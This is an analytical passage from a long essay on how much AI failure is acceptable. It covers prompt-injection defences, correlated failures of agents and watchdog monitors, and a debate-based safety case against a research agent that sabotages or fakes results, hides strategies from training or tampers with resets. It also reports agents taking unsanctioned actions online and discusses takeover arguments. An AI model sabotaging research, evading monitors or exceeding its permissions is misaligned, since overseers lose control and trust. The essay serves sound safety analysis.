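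A third defence is to limit what a successful attack can achieve. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, uses one language model to turn the user's request into a short program, and a second model, which cannot take actions, to read untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks which values came from the untrusted text. If one of those values is an unfamiliar email address, the software can ask the user before sending anything to it. Attackers may fool the second model as often as before, but they gain much less. Willison notes that CaMeL's developers don't call the problem solved, because users have to write and maintain the security rules, and people who get too many approval requests start approving everything.

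A defence that would fail against attackers may still be very useful against accidents. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its programming agent, and replaced one request for permission in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands, according to Willison. Blocking 89% is a great improvement on human reviewers if the danger is an agent that occasionally deletes the wrong files, but it is poor protection against an attacker who can keep trying until something gets through.

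Even without an attacker, an agent's search can pick out a checker's rare errors. Suppose an agent generates 10,000 plans and carries out the one that a checking program rates highest. The checker rates 99.9% of plans correctly but greatly overrates the other 0.1%, which are bad. There is a better than 99.99% chance that the 10,000 include at least one overrated plan, and if overrated plans get the highest scores, the agent will choose one of them. If the checker instead missed the flaws in one plan in 1,000 without giving those plans higher scores, the chosen plan would be bad only about one time in 1,000.

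### Shared faults

Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the copies fail independently, about one fails per day. Sometimes two or three do, but the chance of ten or more failures on the same day is only about one in nine million. If the failures instead come from a fault that all the copies share, almost every day passes without a failure, but about once in 2,700 years all million copies fail together. The failure rate per copy is the same in both cases, as is the average of one failure a day across the company.

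Whether independent failures or a shared fault is worse depends on how the harm adds up. If every failure costs the company a $100 refund, it pays an average of $100 a day either way. If the failures are cars that stop in the middle of the road, a shared fault is worse, because a city can tow one car a day but can't cope with a million in one morning. Independent failures are worse when a single failure is a disaster, since they would cause one on 63% of days, while a shared fault would do so only about once in 2,700 years.

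Copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers set during training), but they don't all receive the same inputs. If a rare question triggers a fault, only the copies that receive that question will fail. Copies fail together when the trigger reaches all of them, as a calendar date, a major news event or a faulty update would.

Shared faults also undermine backups. Clymer and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an agent and two "watchdog" models that check it would all have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe. If each misbehaves independently on one task in 1,000, all three do so on one task in a billion. But if there is also a one-in-10,000 chance of a fault that makes all three misbehave together, the combined rate rises to about one in 10,000, and making each model ten times more reliable on its own would hardly change it.

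Failures could coincide for several reasons. Models with similar training data may make the same mistakes, one malicious input may disable the agent and the watchdogs together, and models that are only pretending to be safe may all wait for the same opportunity. Clymer and colleagues think developers can deal with similar mistakes by training the watchdogs on different data and measuring whether their errors still coincide. It is harder to rule out that models are pretending. When failures are independent, developers who expand a deployment gradually can see the failure rate rising before several failures coincide, but correlated failures may come without warning.

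A clean record is also weaker evidence against a shared fault. If none of the million copies fails in a year, that is 365 million copy-days of evidence about independent failures, but only 365 days of evidence about a fault that would strike every copy on the same day.

### Irreversibility

Developers make many systems safer by letting them fail, finding out why and fixing the cause. Suppose a system has ten independent faults, each with a 1% chance of causing a failure in any year. If developers can repair the damage and remove the fault every time, the system will fail at most ten times. If the first failure is final, there is about a 63% chance that it happens within ten years, and nobody will be able to use what they learn from it.

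Even after the 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts on the email assistant, Willison would not recommend deploying a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

Even an irreversible catastrophe may come with warnings, however. If an AI system tries to copy itself out of its developer's servers and fails, the developer may notice and tighten security. For this reason Clymer and colleagues reject the usual formula for repeated independent trials as a model of such risks. In the simplest version of their alternative, the developer withdraws all its systems after the first attempt it catches. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. Once attempts begin, the probability of that is

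P(success) / (P(caught) + P(success)).

If 1% of attempts succeed and the developer catches 49%, the risk that one succeeds before the developer catches one is 2%, even if the systems would otherwise keep trying forever. The formula for 1,000 independent attempts would have given more than 99.99%. The 2% may be too low, though, because a system whose failed attempt goes unnoticed may learn about the developer's controls and do better next time. Clymer and colleagues suggest accounting for this by giving the system some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

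Irreversibility is a reason for a lower threshold, but it doesn't by itself justify a threshold of zero. Road deaths are irreversible, and people still drive. Not using a system can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a patient dies waiting for a diagnosis that a fallible program could have given in time.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

When none of these four problems is serious, a known error rate may be good enough. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes such a setting in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour then matters, measured over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes setting, one bad decision can do unacceptable damage.

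The low-stakes condition is demanding for powerful AI. It requires that all the world's AI systems together can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from humans. If they try, retraining has to change their behaviour before anything irreversible happens. Christiano warns that low-stakes settings can still be dangerous, because a situation can deteriorate in many small steps that humans don't understand.

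The formal definition concerns a system that makes T decisions. No single decision can matter more than ρ (rho), the largest possible difference in expected value between two outputs if the system behaves well from then on. The retraining delay is k, so developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k. The goal is to keep the system's regret, its total loss compared with an aligned system, at most of order ρk√T.

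"Of order" leaves out a constant factor. If that factor is 1, ρ is $10 and k is 100 decisions, the bound works out as follows.

| Decisions | Maximum total loss | Maximum average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $10 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| 100 million | $10 million | 10 cents |

The bound is useless at 10,000 decisions, because even a system that always made the worst choice would lose at most $10 per decision. It becomes more useful as the number of decisions grows. The system may behave badly for a while whenever conditions change, but retraining corrects it, so the total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

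Christiano's argument for the bound adds up the losses, each at most ρ, from individual decisions. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, provably keeps such a sum to order √T if the function it minimises is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. The functions minimised in training neural networks are not convex, so Christiano gives reasons to expect a similar bound for them but no proof. The argument also starts by assuming a perfect training objective, one that gives the exact value of every decision.

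The product ρk is roughly the damage that AI systems can do before retraining, and running more copies increases it. If a million copies each make 100 decisions between updates, and each bad decision costs $10, a fault they all share could cost $1 billion before anyone corrects it. Running a million copies of a model instead of one could therefore turn a low-stakes setting into a high-stakes one.

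### A safety case that allows errors

It is hard to provide a near-perfect objective for a system that knows more than the people who grade it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, propose doing this through debate. Two AI systems argue over a question, a human or a model that imitates human judgment decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. If honest answers are easier to defend, the systems should learn to be honest.

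The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, outline a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The system is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. A separate copy of the agent advises them but cannot run code.

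The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better by debating differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Because training continues during deployment, the error rate never drifts above a slightly higher fraction, ε (epsilon).
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

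The first three claims together establish a bounded-rate claim, and the fourth is needed to show that the bound is low enough. Buhl and colleagues support the fourth with facts about the setting. Unless it escapes, the agent can affect the world only through what it sends out of the data centre. They expect humans to have less systematic bias on the questions involved. Regular resets limit how many bad actions the agent can coordinate. Before anyone uses a paper, a checking model debates it several times, and it has to pass every time.

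One safety argument starts from the assumption that every error is the worst one possible, because a scheming system might save its errors for the cases in which human judges can't catch it. The rest of the argument is that effective sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, and that an agent with error rate ε can't take that many in one run.

Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and Z is 10. The agent makes one error per run on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. But an agent could make ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others. Its error rate would still be 0.1%, and it would succeed at sabotage in 10% of runs. So the safety case also has to show that errors don't cluster. Buhl and colleagues recognise that their argument also fails if the agent can coordinate across runs. It might do this by interfering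 with the resets, or even without communication between runs, since the same underlying system produces them all.

If debate training leaves an error fraction of ε′, the regret bound also changes, becoming one of order ρk√T + ρε′T. The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With the same figures as before and an ε′ of 0.1%, the two terms are equal at ten billion decisions, and after that the second is larger. The average loss per decision then approaches ρε′, or one cent. Whether that is tolerable depends on the use, and continuing the same training for longer won't bring the loss any lower.

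Much of this safety case is still hypothetical, and Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong argument of this kind. They called the lack of "exploration guarantees" a major gap. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them, and they had ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method. They had only weak evidence that ordinary training would find the equilibrium in a realistic time. They hoped that a new form of debate would stop a dishonest debater from winning with an argument whose flaw is too hard to find. However, it assumed that small changes in the judges' probabilities wouldn't change the outcome, and they had no evidence for this yet. They expected that getting good human judgments would be among the hardest parts.

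The setting also has to be as isolated as the safety case says. In July 2026 the same institute deliberately gave AI agents internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation. Willison recounts that, across 122 attempts at two challenges, the institute found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the internet, some of it directed at real people and organisations. The incident shows how quickly the stakes can rise when a system has an outside connection.

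A research agent may not stay low-stakes even if it is properly isolated. Buhl and colleagues hope that such agents will do alignment research to make later, more dangerous systems safe. If a developer relied on one false paper to control one of those systems, that error could matter a great deal, so the checks on each paper would have to be much more reliable than the agent's average action.

They say the safety case doesn't work in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can be unacceptable and retraining after an error may come too late. They suggest holding debates about possible actions before the agent takes any, and having the agent generate many candidates to reduce the loss further. This might keep the error rate from drifting, but they don't think it would be enough to show that the remaining errors are harmless.

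## Arguments that move from one claim to the other

Buhl and colleagues' doubts about high-stakes settings concern one training method. Other writers start from the general fact that some failures always remain and conclude either that advanced AI must end in disaster or that its failures are nothing to worry about. Most of these arguments, when written out as numbered premises, have a step where the claim changes, and a reader can usually work out which premise is missing there.

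### Zero bugs for a hundred years

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can permanently control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives the probability Yampolskiy puts on an AI catastrophe as 99.99%. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down a podcast interview in which Yampolskiy compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. Shortened a little, the argument runs:

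1. Permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have zero bugs for a hundred years or more.
2. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) never gives complete certainty.
3. So a superintelligence will have a bug at some point.
4. After an existential catastrophe there is no second chance.
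5. So nobody can control a superintelligence in the long run.

Premise 1 wrongly assumes that any bug is fatal. Airliner software has bugs, yet the planes nearly always land safely. Steps 2 and 3 support the claim that the bug rate is nonzero, but the conclusion depends on a claim about catastrophes.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) moves from a nonzero error rate to an unacceptable one through the value judgment that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". This judgment sets the acceptable error rate at zero, so any nonzero rate is enough to make a system unacceptable. But a nonzero error rate doesn't make catastrophe likely, so the argument can't support a 99.99% estimate of its probability.

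A better argument uses some of Yampolskiy's other premises: that AI systems will keep improving and modifying themselves, that they can store parts of their code where nobody can check it, and that malicious people will keep interfering with them. Each year therefore brings another chance of disaster, and over enough years a disaster should happen.

Whether it must come up depends on how the yearly chances change. Let hₙ be the hazard in year n, meaning the probability of disaster in that year if none has happened before. The probability of getting through N years is

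(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_N).

If the hazard is 1% every year, the probability of avoiding disaster for N years is 0.99^N. This falls below one half after 69 years and keeps falling towards zero, so disaster is certain in the long run. Any constant hazard above zero, however small, has the same long-run result.

If the hazard falls over time, the chance of never having a disaster depends on the sum of all the yearly hazards. For a small yearly hazard h, the chance of getting through the year, 1 − h, is very close to e^(−h), so the chance of getting through every year is close to e raised to minus the sum. If the sum grows without limit, that chance is zero. If the sum is finite, and no single year is certain to bring disaster, it is above zero. For example, if the hazard starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, the hazards add up to 10%, and the chance of never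 having a disaster is about 90.5%.

Disaster is also certain eventually if the hazard falls too slowly. For example, if the hazard in year n is 1%/n (1%, then 0.5%, then 0.33%), the sum of the yearly hazards grows without limit.

| Yearly hazard | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive a million years | Survive forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | Practically 0 | 0 |
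| 1% divided by the year number | 94.9% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 0 |
| Starts at 1%, drops by a tenth each year | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

In the middle row, disaster is inevitable, but the chance of having escaped it stays above one half for about 10^30 years. For about the first 12,000 years, that world is also safer than the one in the bottom row, where disaster may never happen. Whether disaster is inevitable in the long run is therefore a poor guide to the risk over any period that people plan for.

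To repair the argument, Yampolskiy would need a reason why the hazard can't fall fast enough and a rough estimate of its size. Self-modification and malicious users are decent reasons to think it won't fall to zero, but developers learn from failures, and better AI may help them find faults. The size matters just as much, because a constant hazard of one in ten billion a year makes disaster eventually certain but gives an average wait of ten billion years, about twice the Sun's expected remaining life. A 99.99% chance of disaster within a century would need a constant hazard of about 8.8% a year. The premises about bugs are consistent with a hazard that high but don't support it.

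The argument from a constant hazard also implies more than Yampolskiy wants. Asteroids and supervolcanoes presumably pose some small risk every year, so by the same reasoning humanity would be doomed in the long run even without AI. The important questions are how much risk AI adds and when.

In the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy limits the claim to the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and grants that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe. If people could stop somewhere between the two, the argument wouldn't apply to what they built. Yampolskiy answers that advancing technology will eventually force everyone to face the hardest case, which is a prediction about human choices rather than software.

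### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make eventual failure a premise and draw a startling conclusion from it. The three philosophers imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, so the kind thing is to refuse. Their argument about AI has the same form:

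1. We are sure that a safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.
5. So we shouldn't provide AI safety measures.

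They offer this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They also exempt tasks like sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't become more dangerous over time.

Premise 1 is the obvious candidate, and Cappelen and colleagues defend it with three observations about AI. First, safety measures depend on "bottlenecks" such as human programmers and regulators, whose reliability has a realistic upper limit. Second, near-perfect safety requires precision, which becomes disproportionately harder to achieve as the required level rises, while causing damage requires none. Third, even if AI's power to protect people keeps pace with its power to harm them, the balance will fluctuate, and a short lapse could be devastating.

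An upper limit on reliability below 100% shows that the error rate is nonzero, but not that failure is certain. If the limit were 99.9999% a year, a system operating at that limit would have about a 0.01% chance of failing in the next century. The difficulty of achieving precision is a reason to expect a higher rate, but it doesn't establish how high.

The argument from fluctuation is more promising because a catastrophe has repeated chances to occur. Suppose safety has a lead over danger that goes up or down by one step each year, and a catastrophe occurs when the lead reaches zero. If both directions are equally likely, the lead is certain to run out eventually, however large it was at the start. But if it goes up with a probability of 60% and down with a probability of 40%, a lead of ten steps has only a (40/60)^10 chance of ever running out, or about 1.7%. So the premise that failure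 is eventually certain holds if safety and danger are evenly matched, but not if safety gains on average. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will gain, since harm is easier to cause. They may be right, but their doubt doesn't justify being sure that it won't.

One objection to "simple optimism", the view that safety measures will make disasters much rarer without eliminating them, is that a longer wait for the next disaster allows AI to become more powerful, which makes that disaster worse. But the later disaster may never happen. Suppose that without safety measures a weak AI soon kills 10,000 people, while with them there is a probability q that a stronger AI later kills a million. The expected number of deaths with safety measures is q × 1,000,000, so they save lives on average if q is below 1%.

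The same calculation suggests a way to repair the argument. If the later failure would kill all eight billion people, the safety measures are worthwhile only if q is below one in 800,000, and few people would claim to know that it is. This version relies on the size of the later disaster rather than its certainty, which makes it much harder to dismiss.

The argument still has a gap, because it treats the small early disaster as a replacement for the large later one. A climber who breaks an ankle may give up climbing, but if AI developers carried on after 10,000 deaths, the world could suffer both disasters. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack to succeed is a larger one, but you should obviously save it anyway.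 Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be as sure of a final AI catastrophe as of the attacks in this story, and that safety measures might bring the catastrophe forward by attracting investment. They also admit that the net effect is complicated. The case against safety measures then depends on how governments and companies would react to a disaster that kills 10,000, which the numbered premises don't mention.

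### Yudkowsky and Soares against MacAskill

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are as pessimistic as Yampolskiy, but they don't ask for perfection. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. *IABIED Book Review* quotes this thesis in full.

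In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some world-changing engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not require "provable" alignment or an AI that shares human values exactly. He thought that anyone who could get the chance below 50% could probably get it below 5% with slightly more work.

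A threshold of 50% is absurdly lenient by any normal standard. To say that nobody can meet it with current methods is to make an unreachability claim, and the fact that no system is perfect does nothing to support it. The support has to come from an account of how training works. Replies to the book's critics by its allies suggest roughly this argument:

1. Training gives an AI a jumble of drives that produce good behaviour in situations like those it trained on.
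2. A superintelligence will have options that nobody foresaw or trained it for.
3. Among those options, the ones that best satisfy its drives will almost certainly leave no room for humans.
4. By then nobody will be able to stop it.
5. So everyone dies.

The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a short review that an AI can be imperfectly aligned without being catastrophically misaligned. Even a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips might not try to take over. If it were risk-averse, preferring a guaranteed amount of resources to a gamble between double that amount and nothing, it might choose to work for humans for a salary.

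*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, works out how large the salary would have to be. Suppose an AI values resources worth w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w). The first few hundred dollars then matter a lot to it and further billions hardly at all. It thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It prefers the payment if

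0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50,

which is true when x is at least $394. Spread out over time, that comes to about 10 cents a day. On the same odds, an AI that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would want about 98% of the universe.

If the example is right, an imperfect AI won't necessarily take over, because this one has entirely the wrong goal and still cooperates. But the deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it is 99% sure of winning and 95% sure of being paid, no sum will persuade it. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts this and proposes making deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could then help to align the stronger ones. Developers would also have to train an AI to be risk-averse, though the paper argues that risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately.

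MIRI's Rob Bensinger answered MacAskill's review in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger agrees that alignment needn't be perfect, but worries that an AI keeps finding new and better options as it grows more capable, so goals that are close enough today may not be later. Risk aversion might not help, because seizing control can be the safer choice for the AI. For example, humans who stay in charge might build another AI that threatens it. Bensinger also expects an AI to stop keeping its promises once it has the power to take over.

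The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly argues, in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, that developers could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error, but that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time now won't necessarily lead to a good outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues more bluntly in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that imperfect alignment in a superhuman AI is catastrophic misalignment, and that this is the book's whole thesis.

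Nobody in this exchange thinks that a failure rate above zero settles the matter. The disagreement is about premise 3, specifically whether some imperfect goals stay harmless as an AI grows more capable. For instance, an AI that nearly always lets people correct it would be imperfect, but its developers might be able to fix its flaws before it did much damage. To establish unreachability, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that nobody using current methods can produce such a system, not just that most imperfect goals are dangerous. By 2026, some specialists thought current methods might be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* mentions Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit a job in AI safety because existing strategies seemed sufficient.

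One of Bensinger's best arguments describes a ruler who feels safe from a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but there is still a first day on which a coup would succeed, and tests of the general's loyalty before that day may reveal little about what happens after it. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify a superintelligence's loyalty in advance, but it doesn't show that the general is disloyal. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay conflates unverifiable loyalty with disloyalty by asking for "justifiable cause to believe" that an AI won't kill everyone, a test that a safe system could fail for lack of evidence.

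The distinction may matter less for policy than it seems. Clara Collier, a magazine editor who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* critically, replied to its defenders in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Collier thinks the book tries to prove that current techniques must fail and shows only that they might, but would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*.

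Bensinger uses this weaker claim too. A plan to race to superintelligence depends on several disputed assumptions, and Bensinger finds it hard to be more than 90% confident that all of them hold. That leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin, and nobody would put their family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. MacAskill responded that a 10% chance of ruin isn't what the book argues for. That is correct, but it doesn't make 10% acceptable. MacAskill's own strategic picture allows for a takeover risk of 1% to 40%, and he calls the current situation crazy.

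This argument moves from the strong claim that everyone will die to the weaker claim that the risk is too high to race ahead. The strong claim requires a proof that covers every system anyone could build with current methods, while the weaker one requires only a rough estimate of the risk under the current plan and a threshold for acceptable risk below that estimate. The weaker claim is much easier to defend and may be enough to justify slowing down. But it doesn't show that only a worldwide halt would help, since a dozen smaller measures might reduce a 10% risk to 1%. MacAskill favours trying as many of those measures as possible.

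### Normal accidents

Long before this dispute, sociologists had a similar one about nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, five years earlier. Perrow looked for systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, where one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. The argument goes:

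1. In any large system, parts and people sometimes fail.
2. Where interactions are complex, small failures sometimes combine in ways that nobody foresaw.
3. Where coupling is tight, the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it.
4. So systems with both properties will inevitably have serious accidents.
5. So society should abandon such a system if an accident could be catastrophic and there are reasonable alternatives.

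Perrow was unusually careful about step 4. He warned that "normal" describes a characteristic of the system and is "not a statement of frequency", just as it is normal for people to die even though each person dies only once.

Step 5 can't follow from inevitability alone, and Perrow didn't claim that it did. He also considered how many people an accident could kill and what would be lost by doing without the technology. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, but to keep chemical plants and airliners and make them safer, even though these are complex and tightly coupled too. The argument doesn't include an accident rate, so it is hard to say whether a reactor that will inevitably have an accident will have it in ten years or in ten thousand.

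Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. Their examples were US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They credited the good records to constant training, people checking each other's work, and letting whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor can stop flight operations.

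These findings are consistent with step 4, since a low accident rate is still above zero. They also show that a system can be complex and tightly coupled without having frequent accidents, though a reader of step 5 is likely to assume otherwise.

The political scientist Scott Sagan then compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The book describes a long list of near misses in an arsenal that had looked like a success for high reliability because there had been no accidental nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the wrong alarm ring, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped the planes before they took off.

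Here the alarm, a safety measure, caused most of the danger. The clean record was also misleading about the rate, because it was partly due to luck. A defender of high-reliability organisations needs evidence that the rate is low, and near misses are some of the best evidence available when disasters are rare.

The carriers show that good organisation can make a dangerous technology reliable, but this is only partial encouragement for AI companies. Carrier crews had practised much the same operations for decades, whereas an AI company may replace its main model every few months, so one model's record may not apply to the next.

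### "Nothing is perfect"

People who want to reassure the public tend to leave out the rate as well. The simplest version of their argument has three steps:

1. Every technology carries some risk.
2. We accept other technologies anyway.
3. So we should accept AI.

The missing premise is that AI's risk, given its benefits, is no worse than the risks we accept. Someone arguing about aviation can supply the equivalent premise. Cappelen and colleagues note that safer planes may have led to larger planes and therefore deadlier crashes, but nearly everyone thinks mass air travel is worth an occasional crash. They add that we would be less comfortable with that judgment if we were moving towards vehicles that carried millions at once.

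A risk can be smaller than another danger and still be unacceptable. Axios reported in September 2026 that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, regards any estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as a wild guess but thinks one is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He may well be right, but the comparison is reassuring only if the risk of nuclear war is acceptable, and hardly anyone thinks it is. If that risk were 1% a year, for example, an AI risk ten times smaller would still add up to about 9.5% over a century, on top of the nuclear risk.

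A related argument replaces "nothing is perfectly safe" with "nothing is perfectly certain". In 2025 Zack Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on a trust that helps oversee Anthropic, criticised Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that "the evidence for imminent existential risk is far from airtight". Robinson wanted to accept uncertainty and leave room for AI's benefits. Mowshowitz called this a non sequitur, and as it stands it is one, because the evidence for a 20% risk could also be far from airtight. Weak evidence that a risk is high should lower our confidence in a high estimate, but to conclude that the risk is tolerable, we need separate reasons to place an upper bound on it.

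The comparison with human error is often stronger, because having people do the work is a real alternative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told journalists in May 2025 that AI models probably make things up less often than people do, though in more surprising ways. If that is true for a given job, refusing to use AI for it because AI makes mistakes would be an example of Demsetz's nirvana approach.

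A comparison of human and AI error rates can support a decision only if it uses the same tasks and counts errors of the same severity. If AI errs in "more surprising ways", that could matter a great deal, because colleagues have learned which mistakes to expect from each other and may miss an unfamiliar one. Anthropic's test of how well people and auto mode caught dangerous commands is a good example because it gave both the same task.

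Yampolskiy doubts that matching the human error rate would satisfy anyone, because society is unlikely to tolerate a machine's mistakes even if they are rarer than a person's. This seems plausible as a forecast of public opinion, but it doesn't explain why people should prefer a driver or doctor who makes more mistakes. For catastrophes, there is no human failure rate to beat, because no ordinary employee can make a mistake that kills everybody.

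The remaining argument is that no disaster has happened yet. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who takes the risk from rogue AI seriously, objected to Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025 partly because existing AIs had shown no malice. Mowshowitz replied that the danger comes from indifference, not malice, and that past systems were too weak for their indifference to matter. Collier argued more modestly that many methods of supervising AI have worked fine, so past failures don't prove that future ones are inevitable. But Collier expects the margin for error to narrow as systems advance.

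A record with no failures puts some limit on the failure rate, though often a loose one. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 20% in each of the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, there would still have been about a 41% chance of avoiding one. So four years without a catastrophe are decent evidence against a risk of 60% a year, but very weak evidence against a risk of 20%. They are even weaker evidence about the systems of 2030, because safe behavior by AI with little power may not predict safe behavior by AI with much more. Human extinction raises a further problem, since anyone who checks the record will find that it hasn't happened. If it had, nobody would be there to check.

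### A short test

To test an argument of either kind, replace its vague words with an extreme number and see whether it still sounds just as convincing.

1. Write down the failure in the premises and the failure in the conclusion. If one is a bug and the other is the end of the world, look for a premise that connects them.
2. If the argument concludes that the risk is too high, suppose the failure rate is one in a trillion over the period that matters. "No software is free of bugs" is still true, so it can't be what makes the risk too high.
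3. If the argument concludes that the risk is low enough, suppose the rate is one in ten. "Every technology has risks" would then recommend Bensinger's plane.
4. If the argument fails step 2 or 3, ask for the missing rate, the period it covers and the threshold. Someone who can supply them has a better argument than the one they started with.

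## How engineering and public safety set acceptable risk

Engineers can try to measure a failure rate, but somebody has to choose what rate is acceptable. Regulators in older industries have done this for decades, and proposals for limiting AI risk borrow heavily from them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangers at work, explained its reasoning unusually fully in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which describes the principles that regulators start from. Under the equity principle, everyone has a right to some level of protection, so no benefit can justify exposing a person to more than a fixed maximum risk. Under the utility principle, regulators compare what a safety measure costs with the harm it prevents. Under the technology principle, a risk is acceptable once the operator has installed state-of-the-art controls.

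HSE thinks none of these approaches works everywhere. Fixed limits tend to lead regulators to use unrealistic worst-case estimates. Comparing costs and benefits puts no ceiling on the risk to any one person. A rule that always required the best technology would make furniture factories as clean as medicine factories. Koessler and colleagues mention consent as another possible basis for deciding which risks are acceptable, and observe that the ethical view behind a rule can greatly affect which risks it allows, though people rarely state that view.

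### Fixed limits

HSE combines the principles. It sets an upper limit on the yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Workers are paid and can usually leave, which is a reason to give the public more protection. HSE rules out any activity above the limit, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to allow the activity.

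According to Risktec, a safety consultancy, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 as the limit for workers because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced. HSE first suggested both limits for nuclear power stations and has said that the same limits need not apply to every industry, since people accept some hazards more readily than others.

HSE concedes that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the actual risk of death at work was 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 388,565 in services. A mine whose workers died at the maximum rate would have been almost 15 times as dangerous as the industry average, so staying under the limit was little evidence of good safety.

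### As low as reasonably practicable

Below the fixed limit, British law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The standard interpretation of "reasonably practicable" comes from a case about a coal mine. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, an underground passage that miners use. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless they could prove that avoiding the failure had not been reasonably practicable.

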